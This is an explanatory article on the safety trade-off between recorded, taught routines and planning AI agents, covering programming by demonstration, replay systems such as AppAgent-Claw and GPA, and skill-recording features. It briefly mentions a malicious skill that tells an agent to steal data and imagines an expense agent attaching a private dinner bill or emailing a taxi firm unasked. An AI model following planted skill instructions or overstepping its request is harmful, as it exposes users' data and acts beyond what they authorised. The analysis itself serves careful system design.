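# Taught routines and general autonomy in AI agents: the safety trade-off

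## What separates a taught routine from an agent that plans?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that observes an environment and takes actions in it. The environment here is mostly an ordinary computer, and the actions are the clicks, keystrokes and commands a person would use. There are two broad ways to have a machine do a recurring job. The first is a taught routine, a stored procedure that the machine repeats. A person creates one by approving a written procedure or by doing the job once while software records it, and this recording is called a demonstration. The second is a planning agent, which is given a goal and uses an AI model to choose the steps as it goes and revise them when something unexpected happens.

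OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the help page for a feature that records workflows, gives a monthly expense report as its first example. At the end of each month, an employee might open the company's expense site and start a new report. For each receipt in a folder, the employee uploads the file, types the date and amount, and chooses a category. Pressing Submit sends the report to a manager and eventually leads to a payment.

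With a taught routine, the employee does all this in March while a recorder runs. In April, the employee starts the routine and supplies the new month and folder, and the machine repeats the steps with April's receipts. If a taxi receipt is missing from the folder, the report is submitted without it.

With a planning agent, the employee types "file my April expenses". The agent opens the site, compares the folder with the card statement, and finds five charges but only four receipts. It may search the employee's email and find the missing taxi receipt. It may also attach a private dinner bill from the same search, or write to the taxi company for a copy of the receipt. Nobody listed any of these steps beforehand.

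### States, actions and trajectories

A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as which page is open, what the fields contain, and which receipts are in the folder. An action is one thing the machine does to change the state. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in a run, from the first state until the machine stops.

A taught routine can follow far fewer sequences of actions than an agent that plans. Suppose a job takes 20 actions, with 10 possible actions on the screen at each point, for a total of 10²⁰ possible sequences. A recording replayed exactly permits one. A routine with three yes-or-no branches, each met once ("if the receipt is in a foreign currency, fill in the exchange rate"), permits at most eight, and a careful person could read them all before the first run. A planning agent may take any sequence that its tools and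 permissions allow. In practice it will use only a tiny fraction of these sequences, but nobody has specified in advance which ones.

A recording fixes the routine's actions but not the states it will encounter. If the expense site moves its Submit button, the same click lands on something else, and the run becomes a trajectory that nobody demonstrated. To guard against this, a routine can include checks, which are tests that must pass before or after a step, or the routine stops. A check might require that the page title reads "New report" or that the total equals the sum of the receipts. Without checks, the routine's actions are predictable, but little else about the run is.

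Who picks an agent's steps is a separate question from how much agency or autonomy the agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agency as the capacity to act on an intention, which depends on the agent's tools, and autonomy as the extent to which its designers mean it to run without user involvement. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it can have high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with no one watching. By the same reasoning, an expense routine that runs on a timer at two in the morning is highly autonomous, even though a person settled every step months earlier. A planning agent that asks before each click has low autonomy, though it still makes up its own plan. People who talk loosely about the dangers of autonomy often confuse it with planning.

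### Four points on a scale

Real systems lie along a scale between exact repetition and free choice. Four points on it are enough for most comparisons.

| Point on the scale | What the system works from | Who decides each step | April's expense report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal macro | A recording of clicks and keys | The person, while recording | Repeats March's clicks and retypes March's amounts |
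| Routine with parameters and checks | A stored procedure with blanks and tests | The person, in advance; the software fills the blanks and follows approved branches | Files April's receipts and stops if the total is off |
| Planning agent guided by a skill | A goal plus saved instructions | The AI model, after reading the instructions | Probably keeps to the written order, but can depart from it |
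| Planning agent given only a goal | A goal and a set of tools | The AI model | Works out where to file, what counts as an expense and when the job is done |

The weakness of literal macros has been clear for decades. *Eager* (Cypher, 1991) gave two examples from the Macintosh tools of the time. A macro recorded a click at a screen position, so it failed once the user moved the icon that had been there. A macro also could not form the rule "all the words following Dear", so after a user had selected "William" in "Dear William" and "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" in "Dear Mrs. Julie Kincaid", it still could not pick out "Ms. Atkins" in the next letter.

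A routine at the second point on the scale can handle differences between runs. Halbert (1984) observed in *Programming by Example* that a user seldom wants exactly the same thing done again. Some values in a demonstration are parameters, which should change from run to run, such as the month in the expense report. The user picked other values for a reason that the recording does not capture, such as being the first item in a list. A bare recording also has no loops or conditions, and an expense routine needs at least a loop, since April may have more receipts than March. Halbert's system, SmallStar, recorded the user's actions and then let the user edit the result to add what the recording had missed.

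A routine's executor, the program that carries out its steps, may contain an AI model without turning the routine into a planning agent. The model might read the amount off a crumpled receipt or find a Submit button that has moved. It determines only how to perform a step, since the person who taught the routine has already chosen which step comes next.

That division no longer holds at the third point. A skill is a saved, reusable package of instructions, and sometimes code, that an agent loads for a kind of task. OpenAI's feature drafts one from a recording. The draft covers when to use the skill, which values the user must supply, the steps in order and how to check the result. The agent then reads the skill as "reusable context". The same March recording could lead to the first, second or third point, depending on what the software turns it into. The step from the second point to the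 third seems the most important one on the scale, because the model then chooses the next action instead of the person.

Some systems fall in between. *Syll* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an open-source agent that stores a demonstration as a series of steps, each with an expected screen. A model chooses every click, but it sees the previous, current and next demonstrated steps, and the step counter advances only when a new screenshot matches an expected screen. The developers tested it by having it open a video game and load a particular save. With the demonstration, the agent needed three actions and never left the demonstrated path. With only a written instruction, it took 15 steps, three of them off the path, and failed to load the right save. This is one comparison on one task that the developers chose, so it illustrates the gap between the third and fourth points but doesn't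 show how large the gap usually is.

### Published definitions and levels

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang (December 2024), draws the closest published distinction to the one between routines and planning agents. In a workflow, predefined code paths direct the language models and tools. In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use, typically in a loop of acting, checking the result and acting again. The steps of a workflow can still involve plenty of model judgement. In one example, a model writes an outline, checks it against set criteria, then writes the document from it. The model produces new text each time, but the steps always run in the same order. The first two points on the scale belong with workflows and the last two with agents, though a developer normally writes a workflow, whereas a taught routine comes from its user's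 demonstration or approval.

Numbered levels of autonomy are more common than this two-way split and, for the present purpose, less helpful. They have a long pedigree. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles from a distance, with the well-known levels of driving automation as a later descendant. For agents that operate screens, Feng and Chen (2026), in *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?*, propose six:

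- **Level 0:** the user performs every click.
- **Level 1:** the software offers hints, such as suggested wording in an email, and does nothing itself.
- **Level 2:** it executes single explicit commands, such as "Click Login button".
- **Level 3:** it completes several steps within rules and flows that people have approved, and waits for confirmation when something unexpected comes up.
- **Level 4:** it handles linked tasks across several programs and recovers from routine errors.
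- **Level 5:** it takes a request like "I'm onboarding a new employee, please handle everything" and does so in any software.

Feng and Chen put scripting tools at Level 2 and Anthropic's computer-use agent at Level 4. Level 3 includes both commercial office-automation platforms, which run procedures that people have laid down, and language-model agents that generate their own step-by-step plans. A taught routine and a planning agent can share a level because the level reflects how much supervision the system needs.

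Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. An approver of the expense report might see only the final Submit, and an observer could only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts these roles and calls for stricter governance as the level rises. That is sensible for planning agents, but read literally, it would put the two-in-the-morning expense routine in the top class, alongside an agent free to do whatever its tools permit. The scales also differ from one another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of several scales, includes one whose lower levels depend on whether a system automates a single task or a range of them, and "consultant" means the AI on one scale and the user on another.

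### Teaching by demonstration, 1975 to 2026

The idea of showing a computer what to do is about half a century old. In Pygmalion, which David Canfield Smith completed in 1975, a programmer worked through an example, such as the factorial of 6, by moving small graphical objects on the screen, and the system recorded each action in a script. Smith later explained in *Pygmalion* that when a run reached a part with no instructions, the system stopped, asked the user what to do next, and added the answer to the script. This was an early fallback, which is what a system does when a routine cannot continue. The other common fallbacks are to stop without asking or to let a planning agent take over.

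Halbert, who summed up the method as "Do What I Did", pointed out that factories had long programmed robots by moving the robots' arms through the motions. In offices, spreadsheets brought automation to people who did not program. *Excel 2007 VBA Programmer's Reference* credits macros as the main reason for the success of Lotus 1-2-3, the dominant spreadsheet of the 1980s, and repeats a legend that its developers built the macros for testing and included them almost as an afterthought.

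EAGER, from Apple in 1991, had no record button. It monitored the user's actions constantly, and when it detected a repeated pattern, it highlighted in green the item it predicted the user would select next. Once the predictions looked right, the user could click an icon to have it finish the task. Cypher gave it to seven people with no explanation. Most worked out how to use it, but all of them were uneasy about giving up control. Cypher then made it save a copy of anything it was about to change, and added a mode that paused for confirmation before each action.

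Two years later, *Watch What I Do* (Cypher, Halbert and colleagues, 1993) brought the field together in one book covering 18 systems. Few reached ordinary users. *Domain-Independent Programming by Demonstration in Existing Applications* (Paynter and Witten) still described macro recorders as a rare case of the method on standard computers; almost all more ambitious systems had run only in special research software. Commercial work continued as robotic process automation, which uses scripts to imitate an office worker's clicks across business programs. Two of its best-known vendors, Automation Anywhere and UiPath, date from 2003 and 2005.

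Teaching by demonstration returned to mainstream products in the summer of 2026. Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026) says OpenAI released its recording feature on 18 June, and Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported Anthropic's on 21 July. Both features turn a recording into a skill for an AI model to read. Cypher writes that large language models have made the old dream of programming for non-programmers come true. The example on Cypher's home page is "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in plain words and a model writes it without any demonstration.

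### The trade-off as a question

Practitioners broadly agree on what each kind of system is good for. Anthropic recommends workflows for predictability and consistency on well-defined tasks and agents where flexibility matters, and warns that agents bring higher costs and errors that compound. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise hold that agents cope with more variety than systems that follow a set plan, but are often less reliable and harder to interpret. Neither document supports these general judgements with measurements, and both predate the current models. It is better to treat the trade-off as an open question about which tasks still benefit enough from steps fixed in advance to justify the loss of flexibility. Three measures are relevant to this question.

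Predictability is the degree to which the same request leads to the same actions and the same result. A predictable result can still be wrong. If the employee chose the wrong category for train tickets in March, the routine will use it every month.

Taught routines and planning agents can fail differently under drift, which is any change in the software, the data or the circumstances after someone taught the routine. Suppose the expense site splits "Travel" into "Rail" and "Air". A routine may halt with an error message, which is a nuisance, or it may select whatever is now in the old menu position and continue. The second failure is a silent error, meaning a wrong action that raises no alarm. A planning agent will more likely read the new labels and pick one, but a wrong pick is also a silent error.

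Human attention is the time people spend teaching, approving, watching and repairing. A routine needs a lot of it at the start and again each time it breaks. A planning agent needs little at first, and how much it needs later depends on how closely people feel obliged to watch it. Improving one measure can also worsen another. For example, adding a check to the expense routine turns some silent errors into visible stops, but someone has to deal with every stop. A comparison that counts only errors, or only hours, can therefore make either kind of system look better than it is.

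## How does one demonstration become a repeatable routine?

When an employee files March's expenses with a recorder running, it records pointer movements, button presses, keystrokes and screenshots. To turn this recording into a routine, software has to capture enough of the screen to recognise it later, group the raw events into steps, and then determine which values stay constant and which are parameters. On each run, it must find every target again on a screen that may have changed and check that each step had the intended effect.

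### From raw events to steps

A raw recording of a demonstration contains little information. *Help, It Looks Confusing* (Intharah, Turmukhambetov and Brostow, 2017) describes HILC, a system that logs the time, a screenshot, the pointer's position and the state of the mouse buttons. A single left click fills several consecutive lines of this log, and the same lines could be the first half of a double click. A slow click looks much like a short drag. HILC uses a classifier for each kind of action, trained on sample recordings, and searches for the best-fitting way to divide the whole log into actions.

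Fixed thresholds are simpler. *AppAgent-Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats two clicks within 0.35 seconds and 4 pixels of each other as a double click, and a button held for half a second as a long press. It turns any pause longer than 0.8 seconds into an explicit waiting step. Anyone can read these rules, but the system will record a slow double click as two single clicks.

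The recorder also has to save what surrounded each click. AppAgent-Claw takes a screenshot of the whole monitor when the user presses the mouse button, but extracts the area around the pointer only after the user releases the button and it has classified the action. Some recorders add accessibility data, the names and roles of buttons and fields that programs expose for screen readers. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a recorder that lines up input events with video on a common timeline and adds accessibility data where the application supplies it. Many applications don't, particularly those that draw their own controls.

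An older alternative is to ignore the events almost entirely and compare the state of the document before and after each action. *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) describes SMARTedit, a text editor that works this way. If the user corrects a typo, or overshoots with the arrow keys and comes back, SMARTedit uses only the corrected word or the final cursor position. It can do this because it has full access to the document's text and the cursor. A recorder that captures an expense website through screenshots lacks this access, although AppAgent-Claw recovers a little of it by reading the finished text from the active field where it can.

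Language models now do some of the tidying of a recorded demonstration. In *UI-Mate* (2026), a model describes each action from frames captured when it happens and afterward, then groups the steps into named subtasks that the user can revise. The software stores the user's edits separately from the model's output, so neither overwrites the other.

### Why one example is ambiguous

Grouping errors are usually visible to anyone who reads the steps. Errors about what a step meant are harder to spot, because a single demonstration normally fits several meanings equally well. In an example from Lau and colleagues, a user opens a newly created file, expenses.doc. The action could mean "open the file named expenses.doc" or "open the most recently created file", and only one of these will open the right file next month.

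Suppose an accounts clerk opens a list of four unpaid invoices in March and clicks the third, which comes from a supplier called Cedar. That invoice is also the newest and the largest. April's list looks different:

| Row | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder, 4 March, £120 | Cedar, 9 April, £210 |
| 2 | Birch, 11 March, £310 | Elm, 28 April, £640 |
| 3 | Cedar, 26 March, £540 | Birch, 15 April, £330 |
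| 4 | Dale, 18 March, £95 | Alder, 21 April, £705 |

Suppose too that the software can consider only six rules for choosing an invoice:

| Rule | Choice in March | Choice in April |
|---|---|---|
| Second row | Birch | Elm |
| Third row | Cedar | Birch |
| Newest | Cedar | Elm |
| Largest | Cedar | Alder |
| Supplier is Cedar | Cedar | Cedar |
| First over £500 | Cedar | Elm |

March's click rules out "second row" and leaves five rules standing. The set of all programs consistent with the demonstrations is called a version space. In Lau and colleagues' notation, H is the set of programs the software can consider and D is the set of examples, each pairing an input i with the demonstrated output o. The version space is then

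VS(H, D) = { h in H : h(i) = o for every (i, o) in D }

The software runs a version space on a new input by applying every surviving program and collecting the answers. On April's list, the five rules give four different invoices. If the rules are equally likely, Elm's invoice has a probability of 40%, because both "newest" and "first over £500" give it, and Birch's, Alder's and Cedar's have 20% each. Software that acted on its best guess would open Elm's invoice with 40% confidence.

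In April, the clerk gives a second demonstration and clicks Elm. That click fits "second row", "newest" and "first over £500", but only the last two also fit March. A third demonstration will separate these two only in a month when the newest invoice isn't the first one over £500. If April had repeated March's pattern, with Cedar's invoice again in the third row, the newest, the largest and the first over £500, all five rules would still fit.

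Realistic sets of programs are far larger than six, and the "algebra" in the paper's title is a way of building and storing them. A union combines alternative kinds of rule, such as choosing by row and choosing by date. A join chains steps into a program. For a routine of ten clicks with five surviving rules each, the join contains 5¹⁰ programs, or nearly ten million. If the choice of rule at one step doesn't affect which rules are possible at another, the software can store the 50 rules separately instead of listing every combination.

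Lau and colleagues also quote a standard result from learning theory on how many examples would be enough. Let ε be the error rate that the user will tolerate and δ the accepted chance of exceeding it. The number of examples m should satisfy

m > (1/ε) (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

where |H| is the number of programs under consideration. With the six invoice rules, an error rate of 10% and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula asks for 48 demonstrations. With a million rules it asks for about 170, which is a modest increase for so many more rules but still hopeless for a person teaching by hand. The participants in SMARTedit's user study did not want to demonstrate more than one or two repetitions. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the examples, and drift breaks that assumption.

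### Guessing well from one or two examples

Systems that learn from one or two demonstrations therefore depend on prior assumptions about which programs people tend to mean. SMARTedit's designers gave each kind of program a starting probability. In one of their examples, a user deletes the first HTML comment in a file, where the word "sample" comes just before the comment. SMARTedit's first guess, at 36%, was that the user wanted to move to the end of the next "ample". The correct rule, moving to the mark that opens a comment, came second at 26%. It ranked lower because the designers had made five-character search strings the most likely, and the comment mark has four characters. After the user corrected the guess on the second comment, the correct rule's probability rose to 93%.

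Across 30 text-editing tasks, SMARTedit needed one repetition to learn nine of them, two to learn another nine, and between three and 19 to learn the other 12. An author of the paper gave the demonstrations, so the results reflect an expert teacher. The task that took 19 involved converting an array of numbers. After two repetitions, the learned program handled the third to the eighteenth correctly, then failed on the nineteenth, which crossed a row boundary. Two rules had given the same result in every earlier case, and the software used the wrong one. After 16 correct repetitions, a user could reasonably have stopped checking before the error appeared.

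*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) applied the same idea to spreadsheets and is the work behind Excel's FlashFill feature. The user types the desired result for a row or two, and the software fills in the rest of the column. A huge number of programs could extract "706" from "425-706-7709", including one that takes the second number and one that takes whatever lies between the first and last hyphens. The software finds the programs that fit each example, keeps those that fit all of them, and ranks them by simplicity. If no single program fits every example, it divides the examples into groups and learns a condition for telling the groups apart.

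FlashFill's method also offers a sensible solution to the clerk's problem. The software runs all the surviving programs on every row of the spreadsheet and highlights any cell where their results differ, so the user knows where another example would help. In Gulwani's tests, no task needed more than four rounds. A routine for next month's invoices cannot be checked in quite the same way, because next month's list does not exist yet. The nearest equivalent would be to keep the surviving rules and stop at run time whenever they pick different invoices. With HILC, the user instead answers follow-up questions right after the demonstration, when the software finds other parts of the screen that look like the recorded target.

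Extra examples can also expose a teacher's mistakes. When a user of Gulwani's tool typed "Kimberley" instead of "Kimberly" in one of three examples, the software identified that row as inconsistent with the others and suggested the correction. With a single demonstration, the software has no other examples to check it against.

A program that gives the right result on all the available data may still not do what the user meant. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to total the visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder and gave the tool a few examples. It got every row right, but the program it had learned identified picture pages by counting the slashes in their addresses. All the picture pages in that list had six slashes, and no other page did. A picture stored directly in the folder would have had five, and the program would have counted its visits as zero.

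Loops are also difficult. SMARTedit could learn the body of a nested loop but not when to exit it, so the user had to tell it when to exit each time. Of six computer science students who tried such a task, one completed it as intended and another found a workaround. In HILC, the user marks a loop with a special key combination, then gives examples of the items it should cover.

### AppAgent-Claw: matching pictures, then positions

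AppAgent-Claw and GPA, both from 2026, each turn a recording into one procedure without a version space. A language model or a reviewer chooses the parameters, and most of the engineering goes into finding the recorded targets again. Conventional office-automation scripts find targets using identifiers from a page's underlying code, which often break when the page changes. *EchoPath* (2026), which describes another replay system, traces the older approach of finding targets by their appearance to Sikuli, a tool that searches the screen for a saved picture of a button and clicks on it.

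AppAgent-Claw packages a demonstration as a skill that an AI agent can call, but the replay itself uses no AI model. After the recording, the software drafts a description of every step and proposes which typed text could become a parameter. It bases these proposals on clues such as whether the user pressed Enter afterwards and whether the application looks like a messaging program. A person or another AI agent then reviews the steps and screenshots and decides which text can safely vary.

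The reviewer must not add, remove or reorder actions. If the recording is wrong, the user is supposed to record it again. Song and colleagues also advise keeping search terms fixed, because a different search would change the screen that later steps depend on. Fixed terms make the replay more reliable but limit the tasks the routine can handle. An employee who found the March report by typing "March" into a search box would have a routine that searches for "March" every month.

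For each click, the recording holds two pictures of the target: a tight crop of 96 by 96 pixels and a wider one of 240 by 160. At replay, the software searches in three layers:

1. It looks for the tight crop near the recorded position, accepting a match only if the similarity score reaches 0.92.
2. If that fails, it looks for the wider crop across the whole monitor.
3. If that also fails, and the routine's settings allow it, the software clicks at the remembered position, expressed as a fraction of the monitor's width and height.

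The fractions partly adjust for a different display. A click 1,440 pixels from the left edge of a monitor 1,920 pixels wide has a relative position of 0.75, so on a monitor 2,560 pixels wide, the software clicks 1,920 pixels from the left edge. The software skips a picture that is almost blank, since a patch of plain white would match almost anywhere.

After each action, the software can check the screen every 0.2 seconds, for up to two seconds, to confirm that the next step's target has appeared or that the current one has gone. For typed text, it reads the field back. If the application doesn't allow this, the software waits one second and continues without checking. *Syll* describes a similar test, which compares the screen with expected screens and can signal whether to advance, wait or repair.

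Song and colleagues tested AppAgent-Claw on five short jobs, such as creating a note and opening a prepared chat, on a single Mac. They ran each job ten times, and all 50 runs succeeded. AppAgent-Claw located 85.2% of the click targets with the tight crop, 7.1% with the wider crop, and 7.6% from remembered positions. Even 50 successes in 50 independent runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and repeated runs of five jobs on one machine are less informative than independent runs.

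A second test ran three of the jobs three times under each of four conditions: an unchanged baseline, dark mode, zoom within the application and a different starting screen. All 36 runs succeeded, but nine of them were baseline runs. Zoom and the different starting screen were also mild disturbances. The tight crop found 30 of 39 targets under zoom, and 29 both at baseline and from the different starting screen.

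In dark mode, the tight crop found none of the 39 targets and the wider crop found two. The software located the other 37 (94.9%) from remembered relative positions. Song and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, but it seems more accurate to say that the software could no longer recognise most of its targets and clicked where they had been in the recording. The runs succeeded because dark mode changes the colours but not the layout. If an update had also moved the buttons, the same clicks would have landed on something else.

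The checks after each action would not necessarily have caught such a mistake. The software has to match a picture to confirm that the next target has appeared, and the tight crops had stopped matching. The check that an old target has gone passes automatically if the software couldn't find that target in the first place. Song and colleagues don't report which checks were active in these runs. They say that the system assumes the same machine and a similar layout, and that the results don't show how it would handle interface redesigns.

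Switching off the remembered-position fallback would be safer in a routine where a misplaced click could send money. Some runs would then stop even though nothing had moved, as all nine dark-mode runs probably would have.

### GPA: locating a target by its neighbours

*GPA* (Zhao, Liew and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach to a changed screen. The system, GUI Process Automation, is from Salesforce's AI research group. It records one demonstration, then a language model names the steps and picks out the parameters. The paper's sample routine for drafting an email has ten steps and three parameters: the recipient, the subject and the body. Salesforce's *From One Demo to Reliable Automation* adds that users can scroll through the steps to check them and make corrections through a chatbot. When GPA replays a routine, it uses only small models on the user's machine, which read text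 and detect icons.

GPA represents each screen as a graph. Every button, field, icon and piece of text is a node, with its position, size, any text it contains and a numerical description of its appearance. Edges connect each node to its nearest neighbours. For every step, the routine stores the target and the elements around it.

At replay, GPA first compares the stored target directly with everything on the current screen. It accepts the best match only if the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the entropy of the candidates' scores is within a limit of 0.5. Entropy is near zero when one candidate is clearly best and approaches one when several are about equally good. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30 give an entropy of about zero, so GPA accepts the best match. Scores of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.30 give 0.84, which is over the limit, so GPA then uses the neighbours.

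Take a column of identical checkboxes, where the demonstrated one stood beside the word "Edit". GPA considers many hypotheses about where the target is now and how far the layout has stretched. A hypothesis θ has four numbers: the target's position (x, y), a horizontal scale a and a vertical scale b. Given the observed screen Z, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis:

p(θ | Z) ∝ p(Z | θ) p(θ)

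The prior, p(θ), favours scales where either nothing has stretched or everything has stretched in proportion to the window. The likelihood, p(Z | θ), measures how well the neighbours fit the hypothesis θ. If a neighbour was (dx, dy) from the target in the recording, then under the hypothesis it should now be at (x + a·dx, y + b·dy).

Suppose "Edit" was 40 pixels to the right of the checkbox in the demonstration, and the window is now 1.5 times as wide. If the checkbox is now at (300, 420), "Edit" should be at (360, 420). GPA finds the word at (358, 421), so this hypothesis scores well. If the checkbox is instead at (300, 460), "Edit" should be at (360, 460), and the hypothesis scores badly if the text there is "Delete". Closer neighbours count for more. GPA also adds a small constant to each neighbour's score so that one missing label cannot rule out an otherwise good hypothesis.

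There are too many hypotheses to test all of them, so GPA uses a sampling method called sequential Monte Carlo. It scatters trial hypotheses over the screen, gives more weight to those that fit, copies the good ones with small random changes, and repeats until they cluster. This takes less than 0.2 seconds. Salesforce calls the replay deterministic. The steps always run in the same order, but the exact pixel may vary slightly unless the software also fixes its random numbers.

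GPA then calculates a confidence score by multiplying a measure of how well the neighbours fit the predicted position by a measure of how tightly the trial hypotheses agree. With an acceptance radius of 50 pixels, the agreement value is close to 1 when the hypotheses spread over about 5 pixels and falls to about 0.12 when they spread over 100. Because the two values are multiplied, the score is low if either one is low, even when the other is high.

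If the confidence exceeds a threshold, GPA acts. Otherwise it waits a second, takes another screenshot and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts, after which the step fails. Where a wrong click could do serious harm, failing is a better last resort than clicking a remembered position. Each step has to pass this test before it runs, so the test also partly checks that the previous step worked. The last step, which in an expense report is Submit, doesn't get this check because no step follows it.

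The confidence score measures whether GPA has found the recorded target, not whether that target is still the right one. Suppose the clerk had clicked on the word "Cedar" in March. Based on its published design, GPA would probably find "Cedar" in the top row of April's list and click it with high confidence. AppAgent-Claw would search for a picture of March's row and, if nothing matched, click where the third row had been, opening Birch's invoice. The clerk wanted Elm's invoice, but a check that the payment button had appeared would pass in both cases, since every invoice presumably has one. To catch the error, someone would have to write down the rule the clerk had in mind and check against that.

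### The GPA trial

Zhao and colleagues compared GPA with an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 16 desktop tasks, including booking flights, filling in business forms and submitting reimbursements. The Gemini agent received the same demonstration, converted from video into text, so it planned its actions from written instructions rather than from a goal alone.

| Tasks | Average steps | GPA success | GPA time | Gemini 3 Pro success | Gemini 3 Pro time |
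|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 simple | 10.8 | 100% | 17.84 s | 93.2% | 210.66 s |
| 11 hard | 27.27 | 100% | 40.96 s | 87.64% | 383.24 s |
| All 16 | 22.13 | 100% | 33.74 s | 89.38% | 329.31 s |

GPA completed every task and was about ten times faster on average than the agent, which had to call a large remote model for every action while GPA did not. A bigger trial would be unlikely to reverse such a large difference in speed.

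The evidence for the difference in success is weaker. Zhao and colleagues don't state how many times they ran each task or exactly how they scored success. Five tasks run once each and scored as pass or fail could not produce 93.2%, so they must have repeated runs or given partial credit. They also chose the tasks and ran the trial on their own system. They did not deliberately alter the screens between recording and replay, so the trial doesn't test the method for finding targets that have moved, which is the most original part of the design.

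Zhao and colleagues attribute the agent's lower success on long tasks to small errors that compound, and the numbers roughly fit this explanation. A success rate of 93.2% over 10.8 steps implies about 99.35% per step, which would give 84% over 27.27 steps, slightly below the observed 87.64%. GPA avoids this kind of error because it makes no new decisions about what to do next.

The same property limits what GPA can do. It can use a date picker only to select the date from the recording, because selecting another date requires working out which month is showing and how many clicks away the right one is. Routines for filing monthly expenses or booking flights would therefore have to type their dates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI agents could eventually record workflows themselves and repair them when an interface changes. Salesforce describes GPA as a research prototype and says its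 results are early and come from a focused pilot.

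## Does a recorded skill confine the agent that uses it?

Some products that "replay" a recording, such as GPA, use a program that performs only the recorded steps. Others use a planning agent that reads a description of the steps and then chooses its own actions, which a buyer might not expect from the word "replay."

SimDrive, a small developer tool, uses the word in the older sense. According to SimDrive's *Record + Replay*, the tool's replay command repeats a recording "deterministically" and consumes no AI tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for their models. A user can also do a dry run, which checks the prerequisites of every step without performing the steps. This works because the steps are recorded before the run begins, whereas a planning agent may revise its plan halfway through.

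In the newer sense, the recording guides the model without determining its next action the way a script would. The model picks that action by taking into account the recording, the user's request, the current screen and whatever it learned in training.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic save from a recording

The recording features from OpenAI and Anthropic both produce guidance for the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* promised that Codex, its coding agent, would turn a demonstration into an "inspectable, editable skill". Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes an equivalent feature in Cowork, its agent for office work.

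| | OpenAI: Record & Replay | Anthropic: Record a skill |
|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Actions and window content, until the user stops it | Screen, clicks, typing and, unless muted, the user's voice, for about ten minutes at most |
| What the user reviews | A drafted skill, which the user can ask Codex to refine | A proposed skill, or a proposed change to an existing one, to save or dismiss |
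| What the saved skill contains | When to use it, the inputs, the steps and how to verify the result | A file of instructions, which can come with reference files and scripts |
| Tools available in a later run | Screen control, browser actions and installed plugins | Connectors (direct links to services such as Gmail), a browser and, on some plans, screen control |

Anthropic suggests narrating while recording, which can remove much of the ambiguity of a single demonstration. The clerk who opened Cedar's invoice in March, for example, could have said, "I'm taking the newest one."

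Neither company limits a later run to the tools in the recording. An employee might demonstrate March's expense report by clicking through a website, and the agent might then file April's through a plugin. That could well be an improvement, since Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says that Claude, its AI model, tries connectors first because they are the fastest and most reliable route, then a browser, and controls the screen directly only as a last resort. But someone who has carefully reviewed the recorded clicks may know little about the actions the agent will take in April.

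The user doesn't fully control when a skill applies, either. Claude decides whether to load one by reading its description, which can be up to 200 characters long, and it can combine several skills without being told to. Claude might therefore load a skill for monthly expenses when the employee asks for help with a travel refund.

Skills can also move between products. Vaughan notes that Codex saves its recordings in an open format that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor can read, and OpenAI's *Introducing skills in ChatGPT* says users can export skills to other tools that support the format. The same file could then guide one agent that can access only a test account and another that can send email from the company's domain, so whatever confines the agent has to come from somewhere other than the file.

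Both features now work in more places than they did at release. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* reports that OpenAI's also works in ChatGPT Work, outside the coding product. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, on 16 September the company began making everything in Cowork available from any conversation, including existing skills and connectors. In November it started a beta in which US subscribers can link their bank and credit card accounts to Claude. An expense skill recorded in July does not change when its owner links a bank account in November, but the agent that reads the skill may then have access to more than it did in July.

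Anthropic has added a safeguard too. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plans can have third-party skills scanned for malicious content when someone uploads or edits them. The scan might catch a skill that tells the agent to steal data, but it would not detect when an agent misreads a harmless skill.

### What the research on guidance measured

Demonstrations make agents better at their tasks. *UI-Mate*, a paper from a team at Tencent, describes an agent that receives a demonstration as a list of subtasks, each with a goal, a test for completion and a written account of the actions. The account contains no screen coordinates, and the developers call it "advisory rather than executable". If the live screen differs from the demonstration, the agent is supposed to go by the screen.

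The developers trained the agent to work this way. In some training examples, the demonstration matched the screen, in others it matched only partly, and in the rest it was irrelevant and the model had to ignore it. The developers also left minor actions, such as scrolling and closing pop-ups, out of these demonstrations so that the model had to work them out for itself.

On 33 long office tasks, a demonstration of the same task raised the share of runs that met every requirement from 17.2% to 35.4%. On 30 other tasks, the average score rose from 40.3% to 65.8%. The team had picked those 30 because the agent failed them without a demonstration and a stronger agent could solve them, which favours demonstrations. Scores still fell on four of the 30. The team suspects that the agent misapplied the demonstration or that the demonstration conflicted with what was on the screen.

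A demonstration helped in one task, where the agent had to set which bullet a video game character fires. Without a demonstration, the agent chose the right bullet but attached it to only one copy of the character in one level, and concluded that it had finished. The demonstration showed a person first opening the character's reusable template, and the agent that received it did the same.

*Work2Skill* tested written skills of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic use. Its developers collected 350 human demonstrations, had a model turn them into skills, and added the text of each skill to the agent's standing instructions. Across four models, the average score rose by 4.67 to 10.54 points out of 100 on a benchmark of personal office tasks, and by 3.11 to 7.50 points on a set of general computer tasks. When the developers changed the details of the office tasks, for example by asking for a flight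 to another city on another date, the skills still raised scores by 3.93 to 8.64 points.

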